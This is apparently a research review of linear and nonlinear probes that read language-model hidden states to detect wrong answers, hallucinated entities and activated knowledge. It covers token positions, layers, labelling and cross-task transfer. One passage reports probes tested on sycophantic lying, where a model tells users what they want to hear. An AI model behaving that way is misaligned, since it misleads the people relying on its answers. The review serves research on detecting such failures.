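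A probe on the response has no such ceiling, because it can score "Hartford" and "New Haven" differently after the same question. However, its score describes only one sampled response. If a model that usually answers "Hartford" happens to write "New Haven", the response-token score may drop even though the model's stored knowledge has not changed. A pre-response score stays high, as an estimate of available knowledge should.

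If this is right, reading the response should help most when the model's answers vary. *Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026) compared a probe on the last prompt token with one on the average of all response tokens, using three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters that answered numerical questions about company filings. Both probes predicted whether the model's original answer was correct, and Wang resampled each answer eight times to see how much it varied. On the larger dataset, FinQA, the response probe led by 0.09 to 0.10 AUROC when the resampled answers were not unanimous, and by 0.04 or less when all eight agreed with the original. A smaller dataset didn't show this pattern, though its unanimous group had only 44 to 74 wrong answers per model. The filing was in the prompt, so these results concern reading and calculation more than parametric knowledge.

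### Long responses

It is obvious which token to probe in a one-line answer, but a page of biography contains dozens of names and dates, some right and some wrong, and no single token represents them all.

One solution is to keep a separate score for every token. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi et al., 2025) does this for entities such as people, dates and citations. Claude 4 Sonnet, with web search, labelled each entity as supported or not, and a human annotator agreed with 84% of a sample of 50 labels. The score for an entity is the maximum over its tokens. In "born in 2002", for example, only the "02" may be wrong, and averaging would dilute its score. Linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B reached an AUROC of 0.87 for entities in long responses.

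Taking the maximum works less well over longer spans of text. If each correct token has a 2% chance of scoring high by accident, independently of the others, a five-token entity has about a 10% chance of a false alarm, but a 200-token response has a 98% chance.

A probe trained at one position may also work poorly at others. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), which probes texts for concepts rather than correctness, notes that hidden states at intermediate tokens have a distinct average and spread. In its experiments, training on averaged hidden states and scoring by the maximum over tokens never beat training and scoring on the last token.

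The other common solution is to average the hidden states over the response. For a linear probe, this is the same as averaging w·h + b over the tokens, so one decisive token counts for less as the response gets longer. Suppose w·h + b averages +4 at the answer token when the answer is right, −4 when it is wrong, and 0 at every other token. The response averages are then +0.5 and −0.5 for an 8-token response, but only +0.05 and −0.05 for an 80-token response.

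The shrinking gap matters because the other tokens add noise. The first row of this table uses the same numbers and adds independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1 at every token. The second row shows the opposite case, in which every token differs by an average of 0.5 between right and wrong responses.

| Where the evidence is | AUROC, answer token only | AUROC, mean of 8 tokens | AUROC, mean of 80 tokens |
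|---|---|---|---|
| Only at the answer token | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| Weakly at every token | 0.64 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

Noise in real hidden states is not independent across tokens, so averaging would help less than the second row suggests. Still, the example shows that whether averaging is a good choice can depend on the task.

Published comparisons disagree on whether probes work better on a single token near the end or on an average over tokens. *H-Node Attack and Defense in Large Language Models* (2026) reports probes on short texts made of a question and a supplied answer, where the last token is also the end of the answer. In four models, probes on the last token scored 0.04 to 0.24 AUROC higher than probes on an average over the text. *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) found the opposite for summaries, answers and descriptions based on source documents. Its label was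 whether the documents supported everything in the response, and an unsupported statement could appear anywhere. At the best layer for each method, averaging over the response tokens gave AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.80, compared with 0.63 to 0.70 for the second-last token.

Rathmayr and colleagues had an "observer" model read responses written by other models, so their probes can't measure what the models that wrote them recalled. The setup still illustrates the limits of probing the prompt. Six models answered from each set of documents, and a probe at the end of the prompt, which can't distinguish between their responses, scored 0.52, close to chance.

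### Has the position result held up?

Later work also found that the last generated token is a poor default. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*, compared it with the last token of the first sentence, where a model has usually already given its answer. Stopping at the first sentence improved the average AUROC of their probes and of every other detection method they tried. The gain was much larger for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which often kept writing until it hit the length limit, than for Mistral-7B-Instruct, which usually stopped after a sentence. In one case, Llama was asked whether two film directors had the same nationality. It began with "No", then said that both were American and concluded that the answer was yes, so a probe on the last token would have read a different answer from the one that opened the response.

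Wang, Cao and colleagues object to using exact answer tokens because, they argue, finding them requires the correct answer or a second model. The extraction trial by Orgad and colleagues showed that the correct answer is not needed, but extraction still adds a step.

The stronger claim, that the exact answer is the best place to probe, is well supported for short factual answers, though most comparisons there were with other single positions. The good results for averaging over tokens don't contradict this claim, because neither Wang's financial study nor Rathmayr and colleagues tested exact answer tokens, and many of the responses in *Grounding Probes* had no single answer to locate. For measuring activated knowledge in a one-fact response, the last exact answer token is the best-supported choice, and the token after it does about as well.

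### The choice of layer

The best layer is usually between the middle of the network and a little before the end. Orgad and colleagues found the strongest signals in the middle-to-later layers. In Wang's financial study, the AUROC of the averaged probe rose from 0.67–0.70 at the embedding layer, which precedes any attention, to 0.76–0.79 at about two-thirds of the depth, and then levelled off. The starting value is high because the words of a response alone partly predict its correctness. In a smaller pilot, a probe on a randomly initialised copy of one model reached an AUROC of 0.625.

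Rathmayr and colleagues got their best results from layers near the middle of the network, and using the final layer instead lowered AUROC by 0.05 to 0.08. But they searched only the upper half of each network, and the best layer for Llama 3.1 8B was the lowest one they tried. Obeso and colleagues placed their entity probes at 95% of the depth.

Part of this variation probably comes from the labels and positions. At the subject of a question, middle layers contain facts that the model hasn't yet selected for the answer, while at every position the last layers are closest to predicting the next token. A fair comparison of positions therefore has to choose the layer separately for each one, as Orgad and colleagues did. With a single fixed layer, a position could look bad only because that layer didn't suit it.

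Wang, Cao and colleagues developed a way to pick the layer without training a probe at each one. Their method estimates the intrinsic dimension of the hidden states at each layer, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which they vary across a dataset. Intrinsic dimension tends to peak in the middle layers and again near the output. The method picks the first peak that doesn't just lead into a longer rise. Averaged over five question-answering datasets, probes at the chosen layers had AUROCs of 0.725 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 0.853 for Mistral-7B-Instruct. Training a probe at every layer and keeping the one with the lowest validation loss gave 0.725 and 0.846. The gap was wider on two summarisation datasets, where the intrinsic-dimension method scored 0.608 against 0.591 for Llama and 0.771 against 0.712 for Mistral.

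## How probes are labelled and trained, and how far they transfer

No dataset records how much knowledge a model activated for a response, so researchers train probes on a proxy label, such as whether the answer is correct. A probe learns whatever differences in the hidden states separate the labelled groups, and these may reflect something other than activated knowledge.

### The training procedure

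A typical study takes six steps:

1. Sample responses from the model, or supply answers.
2. Label each response.
3. Run each question and response through the model and save the hidden states at the chosen token.
4. Fit a probe to each layer's hidden states, using one set of questions.
5. Keep the layer whose probe does best on a second set.
6. Test that probe on a third set.

Gekhman and colleagues asked about four relations: a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label and a book's author. Each question has one clear answer, but there are so many possible answers that a guess rarely succeeds. They left out capital cities because there are only about 200 to guess from, and birthplaces because a city and a country can both be right.

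A larger model from a different family, Qwen2.5 14B, labelled the answers, following a fixed series of checks whenever an answer didn't match the reference exactly. On 1,080 answers that were also labelled by hand, Qwen's accuracy was above 99%. Exact matching alone scored above 98%, because wrong answers outnumbered correct ones by about 60 to 1, but it found only 19–40% of the correct answers, depending on the relation. Qwen found nearly all of them.

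A probe can also learn test answers from its training data. If a training question asks whom a woman married, and a test question asks whom her husband married, the probe may already have been trained on the couple's names together. Gekhman and colleagues therefore removed training questions about anyone who appeared as an answer in the test set, and vice versa. They trained on 2,000 questions, used about 200 to choose the layer, and tested on about 1,700. Halving the training set made little difference.

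Choosing the layer on questions separate from the test set avoids overstating the probe's performance. Suppose the probes at 32 layers all have a true AUROC of 0.70, and testing on a limited number of questions adds a random error with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each score. If the errors were independent, the highest of the 32 scores would average about 0.74. Errors at neighbouring layers are correlated, so the real overstatement is smaller, but picking the best layer on the test questions still inflates the result.

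### What the label stands for

Correctness is the most common proxy because it requires only a reference answer. Other labels can be much easier or harder to predict.

Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each TriviaQA question and sorted the questions by the pattern of answers. They then trained probes to predict the pattern from the hidden states of the greedily decoded answer alone. Across four models, the probe for identifying questions that drew more than ten different answers had an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.90, compared with only 0.59 to 0.67 for the probe for identifying questions on which the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time. Scattered guessing was therefore much easier to detect than persistent error, which may come from a strong but misleading association with the subject.

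*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* gives a reason why refusal suits probes better than correctness as a label. A model's own computation produces a refusal, so its late hidden states must encode it. Whether an answer is correct also depends on facts about the world, so the model need not represent its correctness.

### Knowing the answer and answering correctly

Gekhman and colleagues identify a specific way in which correctness labels can mislead a probe. A model may or may not know the answer to a question, and a given answer may be right or wrong, which makes four combinations:

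| | The model knows the answer | The model doesn't know the answer |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is correct | Known and correct | Unknown and correct |
| The answer is wrong | Known and wrong | Unknown and wrong |

Models usually answer correctly when they know the answer and incorrectly when they don't. If a researcher labels a model's own answers, most of the training data will therefore be "known and correct" or "unknown and wrong". The probe can separate these groups by detecting whether the model knows the answer, without assessing the answer the model gave.

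Suppose a model knows the answers to 500 of 1,000 questions and gets 90% of those right, but only 10% of the rest. A probe that detects only whether the model knows the answer would classify 90% of the responses correctly and have an AUROC of 0.90. But it would give "Oasis" and "The Smiths" the same score if both were answers to the Boardwalk question.

The model usually assigns made-up wrong answers a low probability, so a probe trained with them may learn to detect likelihood instead of truth. Gekhman and colleagues therefore take their wrong answers from the model's own outputs.

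Knowledge-aware probing trains a probe only on questions the model is assumed to know, meaning those it answers correctly with greedy decoding. The greedy answer serves as the correct example. The wrong example is picked from the incorrect answers among 200 more sampled at a high temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common. Every training question then contributes one right answer and one wrong answer, so detecting known questions no longer helps the probe.

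The assumption can fail because greedy decoding sometimes produces a lucky guess, though this is less common for relations with many possible answers. Likelihood is another possible confound. The correct example is always the model's greedy answer and the wrong one comes from deliberately erratic sampling, so the model probably assigned the correct answer a higher probability in most pairs. However, the trained probe ranked answers better than the model's output probabilities did, so it must have learned more than likelihood.

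Gekhman and colleagues did not test whether ordinary training causes the problem they describe, and evidence from other studies is mixed. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, the share of correct answers ranged from 19.5% to 62.2% across three categories of question. A probe on the hidden state predicted correctness only 2.4 percentage points more accurately than the best baseline using features of the prompt, so correctness was predictable mostly from properties of the question.

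Orgad and colleagues trained a probe on an ordinary mix of right and wrong answers and used it to choose among 30 sampled answers to the same question. Choosing by probe score improved accuracy on all three tasks they tried. On TriviaQA, the gain was 30 to 40 points in some groups of questions, including those that the model usually got wrong but sometimes got right. A probe that detected only whether the model knew the answer to a question would have done no better than random choice. Ordinary training can therefore teach a probe something about individual answers, though the probe may also learn about the question.

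### Labelling tokens in long responses

To train their entity probes, Obeso and colleagues generated long responses to two sets of prompts. The first, LongFact, has 2,280 prompts that ask for detailed factual answers. The second, their own, is much larger and covers specialised topics, famous people, citations and court cases.

Claude 4 Sonnet used web search to label details as "supported", "not supported" or "insufficient information". The researchers counted the last two as hallucinated, so a true detail can be labelled hallucinated if the search failed to confirm it. In a test on paraphrased Wikipedia passages with 904 planted errors, this process caught 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. Label noise at this level limits how well any probe can score.

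The usual linear-probe formula gives each token *i* a probability p(i) of belonging to a hallucinated entity. A high score therefore means the text is probably unsupported, the opposite of what it means for a correctness probe.

Training minimises a loss built from binary cross-entropy, or BCE. For a token with label 1, BCE is −ln p, which is large when p is close to 0. For a token with label 0, it is −ln(1 − p). The full loss has two parts:

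loss = (1 − ω) × [sum over tokens of c(i) × BCE(y(i), p(i))] + ω × [sum over entities of BCE(y(s), highest p in s)]

Here y(i) is the label of token *i*, and y(s) is the label of entity *s*. The weight c(i) is 10 for a token inside a labelled entity and 1 for any other token. Without this weighting, the many tokens outside labelled entities would dominate training.

The second part is the span-maximum loss, which uses only the highest score in each labelled span. Suppose the span is "born in 2002", only the year is wrong, and the probe scores the tokens "born", "in", "20" and "02" at 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. The probe has detected the error, but the token-by-token part of the loss still penalises the three low scores, and its BCE terms add up to 6.3 before weighting. The span-maximum loss is only 0.1. If the date were right, the same 0.9 would give a span-maximum loss of 2.3, so the probe has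 to keep the score of every token in a supported entity low.

The value of ω rises from 0 to 1 during training. Early on, the probe gets feedback from every token, which keeps training stable. Later it can concentrate on the most informative token in each entity.

Obeso and colleagues compared linear probes with LoRA probes. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adds small trainable matrices to the layers before the probe, so training changes the hidden states as well as the classifier. These are the AUROC figures for entities in long answers (LongFact and the medical set HealthBench), the answer entity in TriviaQA, and whole solutions to mathematics problems:

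| Test set | Llama-3.1-8B, linear | Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA | Llama-3.3-70B, linear | Llama-3.3-70B, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| HealthBench | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| TriviaQA | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Mathematics | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

Even the best of these probes misses many errors. On LongFact with the 70-billion-parameter model, the linear probe caught 65% of hallucinated entities and the LoRA probe caught 72%, when each wrongly flagged 10% of supported entities.

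LoRA is better for catching errors, but it is less suitable for measuring activated knowledge because it alters the model under study. A penalty on changes to the model's output probabilities can keep its behaviour close to the original. With a moderate penalty, the 8-billion-parameter model's AUROC on LongFact was still 0.89. But similar outputs don't guarantee that the hidden states carry the same information as before.

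A nonlinear probe is another way to improve detection without altering the model. In *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, Liang and Wang (2025) trained small neural networks on the entity labels from Obeso and colleagues. They report that AUROC rose from 0.90 to 0.95 on LongFact and from 0.83 to 0.92 on TriviaQA, but fell slightly on HealthBench. These gains are uncertain because every row of their results table gives the same value for accuracy and AUROC, which suggests that at least one column is wrong.

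The entity label describes the text, regardless of which model wrote it. Obeso and colleagues trained the probes in the table partly on responses from other models. They separately trained LoRA probes on five models, each on its model's own responses, and tested each probe while its model read the other models' responses. The AUROC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of its value on the model's own text. This transfer is useful for detecting hallucinations but, as with the observer model of Rathmayr and colleagues, it cannot show what the writing model recalled. A high score on another model's text must come from the reading model's knowledge or from the text itself.

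### Mean-difference directions

A linear probe's weights define a direction in the space of hidden states. Logistic regression is one way to find this direction, but a simpler method subtracts the average hidden state of wrong answers from that of correct answers. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) used this simpler method in *Correctness Is a Direction*, taking hidden states at the last token of each supplied answer to multiple-choice questions. They later revised this October 2026 paper and retitled it *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*. The figures below come from the earlier version, which tested five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

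For each of 50 questions, they scaled the hidden states to length 1 and calculated

d = h(question, correct answer) − average of h(question, wrong answer)

They averaged *d* over the questions to get a single direction. The score of a new answer is the dot product of its hidden state with this direction, so scoring needs no further training.

They compared this with a direction that some researchers might consider more natural, the change from no answer to the correct answer:

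d′ = h(question, correct answer) − h(question, no answer)

The second direction was more consistent from question to question but much worse at picking the right answer. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions with mostly four options, the accuracies were:

| Model | Model's own probabilities | Correct minus no answer | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 35.0% | 26.1% | 44.7% |
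| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 41.0% | 35.1% | 61.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 44.4% | 27.6% | 66.5% |

The reason is that *d′* equals *d* plus the change from no answer to an average wrong answer. That change occurs whenever an answer follows the question, so it is large and consistent but carries no information about correctness. For example, suppose a question with no answer has the hidden state (0, 0), its correct answer (5, 1) and its wrong answer (5, −1), ignoring the scaling. The direction *d′* is then (5, 1), which gives the two answers nearly equal scores of 26 and 24, and slight variation in the first number could reverse their order. The direction *d* is (0, 2), which gives scores of 2 and −2 that do not depend on the first number.

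The one exception was a layer three-quarters of the way through Llama-3.2-1B, where the two directions almost coincided and the no-answer version was slightly more accurate (58.0% against 53.2%). In general, though, subtracting a "no answer" state mostly measures whether an answer is present. A probe for activated knowledge could have the same fault if its negative examples were refusals or empty responses.

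The mean-difference method needed few examples. Using 100 questions instead of 50 did not improve it, and logistic regression trained on the same 50 questions gave accuracies within 2.1 percentage points of its own. Judging each answer on its own was harder than choosing among options, and Qwen-2.5-1.5B's direction had an AUROC of 0.693 when it scored each ARC answer separately.

### Transfer across tasks

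If a probe measures how much knowledge a model activates, it should work on questions unlike those in its training set. Orgad and colleagues trained probes on each of their ten datasets and tested them on the others. Most AUROCs were above 0.5, which looks like evidence for a general truthfulness signal.

The researchers then compared the probes with a simple baseline, the lowest logit among the exact answer tokens. The transferred probes rarely beat it, so most of the apparent transfer could reflect the model's ordinary confidence in its output. The comparison also favoured the probes, because the researchers chose the token and layer that worked best on the target dataset and counted a reversed ranking as success, so an AUROC of 0.3 became 0.7.

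Probes did transfer between tasks that need similar skills. TriviaQA, HotpotQA without documents and film casts all depend on recalling facts, and a probe trained on any one of them worked on the other two. Common-sense tasks formed another such group. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several skill-specific signals of truthfulness rather than a universal one. A probe trained on factual recall could therefore plausibly be used on other factual questions, but its score on an arithmetic answer might mean something else.

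Later work has mostly agreed that transfer is difficult. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) cites evaluations that found weak transfer to new datasets, sensitivity to paraphrases and typos, and truth directions that shift with the task and prompt.

The entity probes of Obeso and colleagues are a partial exception. Their training data contained no mathematics, but the linear probe on Llama-3.3-70B detected wrong solutions to maths problems with an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.79 for the best measure of output uncertainty. On the 8-billion-parameter model, the best uncertainty measure did as well as the linear probe, which is what Orgad and colleagues would predict.

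Armstrong and colleagues looked for a geometric explanation by comparing the directions from ARC-Challenge, the biology questions in MMLU (a collection of exam questions) and TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids popular misconceptions. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. In the earlier version, no pair in any of the five models had a cosine above 0.31, and most were below 0.17. They concluded that models represent different kinds of correctness in nearly independent directions.

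The transfer results only partly fit this explanation. The table shows the percentage-point change in accuracy when the ARC direction replaced the model's own probabilities. The last row instead uses a direction from TruthfulQA itself.

| Test | Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | +24.3 | +20.3 | +6.3 |
| MMLU biology | +20.4 | +19.7 | +5.0 |
| MMLU world history | +13.5 | +22.4 | +6.8 |
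| HellaSwag (plausible sentence endings) | −11.0 | −16.7 | −26.7 |
| TruthfulQA | +4.8 | +12.9 | +8.6 |
| TruthfulQA, own direction | +41.5 | +38.1 | +44.9 |

For Qwen, the ARC and biology directions were nearly orthogonal, but the ARC direction still raised biology accuracy by 20.4 points, while the biology direction didn't raise it. The most likely explanation is that the biology direction was a poor estimate, since it was calculated from only 10 to 30 MMLU questions per subject. Noise alone can make two estimates of the same direction look unrelated. If each has a cosine of 0.5 with the true direction and their errors are independent, their cosine with each other is only 0.25.

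The current version of the paper fits the transfer results better. It covers 12 models and reports that the directions from knowledge benchmarks are similar to one another, while the direction from TruthfulQA is nearly orthogonal to them. This supports a shared direction for factual questions, and the paper withdraws the earlier suggestion that each benchmark has its own.

### Transfer across formats, wordings and layers

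A probe can fail when the answer format changes, even if the questions are still factual. In the earlier version of their paper, Armstrong and colleagues used the ARC direction to choose among five free-form answers to each TriviaQA question. This gave 35.3% accuracy, compared with 36.0% for greedy decoding and 46.7% for a perfect choice among the five. They attribute the failure to the mismatch between short supplied answers and long generated sentences, whose last tokens carry different information, but they did not test this explanation separately from the change of benchmark.

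Probes transfer better from long responses to short answers than the other way round. Obeso and colleagues found that linear probes trained only on long responses came within 0.05 AUROC of TriviaQA-trained probes on TriviaQA answers. Probes trained only on short answers scored about 0.10 lower on long responses than probes trained on long responses, however much short-answer data they were trained on. Researchers measuring activated knowledge in long text therefore can't rely on labels from short questions, even though these are easier to collect.

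Wording can also affect a transfer score. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) proposes comparing each probe with a classifier trained only on the words of the same statements, and applies this check to the truth directions that Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark published in 2023. Wording cannot explain how well those probes transfer from comparisons of numbers to statements about Spanish-to-English translations. The word-based classifier scored 49% on the translations, while the published probes for Llama 2 13B and 70B both scored 97%.

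When the training statements used "larger than" and the test statements used "smaller than", the word-based classifier got every answer wrong, because the word patterns that go with a true statement in one set go with a false statement in the other. The 13B probe made nearly the same mistake, scoring 7%, and the 70B probe scored 55%.

Negation can cause similar reversals, depending on the layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple affirmative statements separated true from false almost perfectly from layer 4 onwards. On negated versions of the statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0, so they ranked false statements above true ones. Probes from the middle layers worked on both affirmative and negated statements. Testing only on held-out affirmative statements would not have shown this difference between layer 4 and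 the middle layers, so the data used to choose a layer should include the kinds of variation expected when the probe is used.

### Training on several datasets

A probe can transfer poorly even when the model has a shared signal, because a probe trained on one dataset can use anything that separates the labels there, including features peculiar to that dataset. Training on several datasets with different peculiarities favours the features they share.

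In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), probes trained only on TruthfulQA had AUROCs between 0.39 and 0.66 on three other datasets. Probes trained and tested within each dataset did much better, so each dataset contained a readable signal. Transfer improved in all five instruction-tuned models the researchers tried when they trained probes on three datasets and tested them on a fourth. For Qwen2-7B, average AUROC rose from 0.66 to 0.91. The small GPT-2 model stayed at chance, so joint training doesn't guarantee a general probe.

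*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found a similar limit with Llama-3.3-70B. Probes trained on any one of five types of truth transferred well to the other four but failed to detect sycophantic lying, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. A probe trained on every domain, including sycophantic lying, did well on all of them, which shows that one direction can work on several known domains. Testing whether it works on a new domain requires leaving that domain out of training, as *The Confidence Manifold* did.

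## Whether the probe reads recall, truth or the source of the answer

As Gekhman and colleagues pointed out, a probe trained on correctness labels may detect only whether the model has learned the answer. A probe for recall and a probe for truth would both do well on most test sets, but their results would differ on wrong answers that come from something the model has learned and on right answers copied from the prompt.

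| Answer | Recall score | Truth score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, from memory | High | High | Weights |
| Wrong, from a strong association | High | Low | Weights |
| Wrong, from a guess | Low | Low | Neither |
| Right, copied from the prompt | Low | High | Prompt |

A measure of activated knowledge should follow the recall column.

### Wrong answers that depend on the subject

Cheang and colleagues designed their experiment around the difference between a guess and an error of association. They turned facts from Wikidata, a public database, into 12,293 prompts about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and dates of birth, such as "The name of the father of [subject] is". LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 completed each prompt with greedy decoding.

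To sort the wrong answers, the researchers ran each prompt again while blocking attention to the subject's name. They measured how much the block changed the model's next-token probabilities using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ more. A large divergence means that the prediction depended on the subject. They classed a wrong answer as an associated hallucination if its divergence was above the average for the model's correct answers, and as an unassociated hallucination otherwise.

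The paper illustrates the idea with Barack Obama, whose name often appears near "Chicago" in training text. A model that has learned this association may complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", although the correct answer is Honolulu. According to the paper, the same association gives the right answer to "Barack Obama studied in the city of". This example is mistaken, because Obama taught in Chicago but earned his degrees elsewhere. By contrast, a model that knows nothing about Brenda Johnston may simply guess that she was born in Portland. These examples are only illustrations, since the experiment included no questions about cities.

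LLaMA gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones. Mistral gave 3,354, 1,284 and 7,655, respectively. Associated hallucinations made up about 16% of LLaMA's errors and 14% of Mistral's, but the share depended heavily on how well known the subject was. For the subjects with the fewest Wikipedia page views, 94% of LLaMA's answers were unassociated hallucinations and 1% were associated ones. For the most-viewed subjects, 34% were unassociated and 14% were associated, so associated hallucinations made up nearly three in ten errors.

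Cheang and colleagues then trained separate detectors for the two kinds of error. For each detector, they used 1,000 correct and 1,000 wrong answers for training and 200 of each for testing, with five random splits of the data. The table gives the AUROC for telling wrong answers from correct ones.

| Signal | LLaMA, unassociated | LLaMA, associated | Mistral, unassociated | Mistral, associated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
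| Hidden state at the last prompt token | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| Attention to the subject | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.89 | 0.46 |

The probe detected errors very well when the model had made little use of the subject, but poorly when the model had used the subject and still got the answer wrong. This pattern would be expected if the probe's score tracks recall more than truth. If the hidden state mainly recorded whether the coming answer was true, both kinds of error should be about equally easy to detect.

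The hidden states showed the same grouping. At layer 25 of LLaMA, the average cosine similarity was about 0.5 between two unassociated hallucinations, but about 0.2 between two correct answers or two associated hallucinations. Cheang and colleagues explain that when the model has little information about the subject, the hidden state mostly reflects the wording of the template, which many prompts share. The silhouette coefficient, a standard measure of how well two groups separate, is close to 0 when they overlap. It was 0.40 for unassociated hallucinations against correct answers and 0.002 for associated ones.

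Training the model to decline questions gave a similar result. The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA to refuse questions that had led to unassociated hallucinations and to keep its correct answers to others. On new questions, it refused 82% of those that had originally led to unassociated hallucinations but only 28% of those that had led to associated ones, which is close to the 29.5% it refused among questions it had originally answered correctly.

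A single AUROC can hide a probe's weakness on one kind of error. When a test set pools two kinds, the probe's overall AUROC is the average of its AUROCs for each, weighted by how common they are. If one probe kept LLaMA's AUROCs of 0.69 on associated errors and 0.93 on the others, and 16% of the errors were associated, its overall AUROC would be 0.89. That figure would not show that the probe often failed on the associated errors, which make up about one in six.

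### How far the result depends on the labels

The result follows partly from how the answers were sorted. A wrong answer counts as an unassociated hallucination if information from the subject made little difference at the last prompt token. The probe reads the hidden state at that same token, so it would be surprising if it couldn't tell these answers from the others.

Some of the other evidence is less circular. The hidden states at the subject's own tokens also differed between types of answer, and blocking attention from later tokens doesn't alter those states. In LLaMA's layers 10 to 15, their average norm (vector length) was about 5% smaller for unassociated hallucinations than for correct answers, but nearly the same for associated hallucinations. The link with page views is also less circular, because page views are measured outside the model.

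That link also helps with the worry that an answer can depend on the subject's name without the model recalling a fact. A model that has never encountered Brenda Johnston might still choose a father's name that sounds right next to hers. Blocking her name would change that guess, so the sorting rule could count it as an associated hallucination even though the model recalled nothing. But if most associated hallucinations were guesses of this kind, they should be common for obscure people too, and for those people they were very rare.

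An AUROC of 0.69 is also well above chance. The 95% confidence interval was 0.66 to 0.72 for LLaMA and 0.61 to 0.65 for Mistral, so the hidden states did distinguish some associated hallucinations from correct answers. This could reflect a weak truth signal or the way the groups were chosen. Cheang and colleagues applied the cut-off only to wrong answers, so every associated hallucination has an above-average shift, while the correct answers include cases with small shifts. If half the correct answers fell below the cut-off and the other half had the same spread of shifts as the associated hallucinations, a score that measured only dependence on the subject would rank a random associated hallucination above a random correct answer 75% of the time. A probe that treated weaker dependence on the subject as a sign of a correct answer could therefore reach 0.69 without any information about truth.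 Comparing associated hallucinations only with correct answers above the same cut-off would remove the problem.

The probe's position may have made truth look harder to read than it is. Cheang and colleagues probed the last layer at the last prompt token, before the answer appears in the text. Orgad and colleagues got their best results from middle-to-later layers and the exact answer tokens. A probe on the answer itself might separate "Honolulu" from "Chicago" better than these figures suggest. The experiment used only one-line completions of four relations, and Cheang and colleagues leave long-form text for later work.

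### Two signals in the answer tokens

Luo and colleagues probed the answer, and their attention-blocking test showed that a correctness probe there combines a question-anchored signal, which depends on the question, with an answer-anchored signal, which comes from the answer text alone. In their example, a model answers the question "What is the capital of South Carolina?" by naming Columbia and describing the city. The key words in the question are "South Carolina" and "capital".

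The first hint of two signals came from measuring how strongly attention to those key words affected the probe's loss. The values formed two groups, one near zero and one much higher. If all answers worked in the same way, the values should have clustered around one level.

The blocking test then grouped the individual answers by whether the probe's classification changed. Blocking randomly chosen words in the question had much less effect, so damage to the input in general did not explain the change.

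As a further check, they replaced the subject in questions the model had answered correctly with the subject of another question, so that the answer no longer fitted. The probe's prediction changed far more often for the question-anchored answers. The pattern was similar for probes on the last exact answer token, the token before the answer, and the end of the response.

A second probe could predict which group an answer belonged to from the ordinary hidden states, with nothing blocked. Its AUROC ranged from 0.75 to 0.93 across three models and four datasets. Luo and colleagues used it to divide the answers between two specialised correctness probes. For Llama-3-8B on PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure entities, this raised the AUROC for detecting wrong answers from 0.89 to 0.92. Dividing the answers at random lowered it to 0.76, which is good evidence that the two probes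 had learned different things.

The question-anchored signal is the better candidate for measuring recall, because it depends on the match between a subject and an answer. But the answer-anchored signal may also involve stored knowledge. In the South Carolina example, the response mentions the South Carolina State House, so deleting the question leaves most of the fact in the text, and the model could evaluate the claim from the answer alone. An answer-anchored score can therefore reflect more than style, especially in full-sentence responses.

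Luo and colleagues link the two signals to the limits of what a model knows, partly because the question-anchored answers were more often correct. The way they formed the groups may explain part of this difference. If blocking the question usually makes the probe less confident that an answer is right, then the answers whose classification changes would mostly be ones the probe had first classified as correct, and those answers are more accurate on average.

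Like Cheang and colleagues, Luo and colleagues found that little information flowed from the question when the subject was obscure. But Cheang and colleagues measured how blocking that flow affected the model's next word, while Luo and colleagues measured how it affected the probe. Luo and colleagues also didn't sort wrong answers by association, so their study doesn't show whether a probe on "Chicago" would catch the error.

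### Familiar entities

A model may also represent whether it recognises the subject, separately from whether a particular fact about it is right. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for such a signal with sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Researchers can then check when each direction is active.

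They asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and as unknown if it got every one wrong. They left out the cases in between. They read the hidden state at the last token of the entity's name, which is a prompt token. For each direction, they subtracted the share of unknown entities that activated it from the share of known entities that did.

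Some directions were active almost only on known entities and others almost only on unknown ones, and the best worked for all four entity types. The separation between known and unknown entities peaked around layer 9 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B. Small changes to a name switched which direction was active. The known-entity direction was active for "Michael Jordan" and the film "12 Angry Men", and the unknown-entity direction was active for "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

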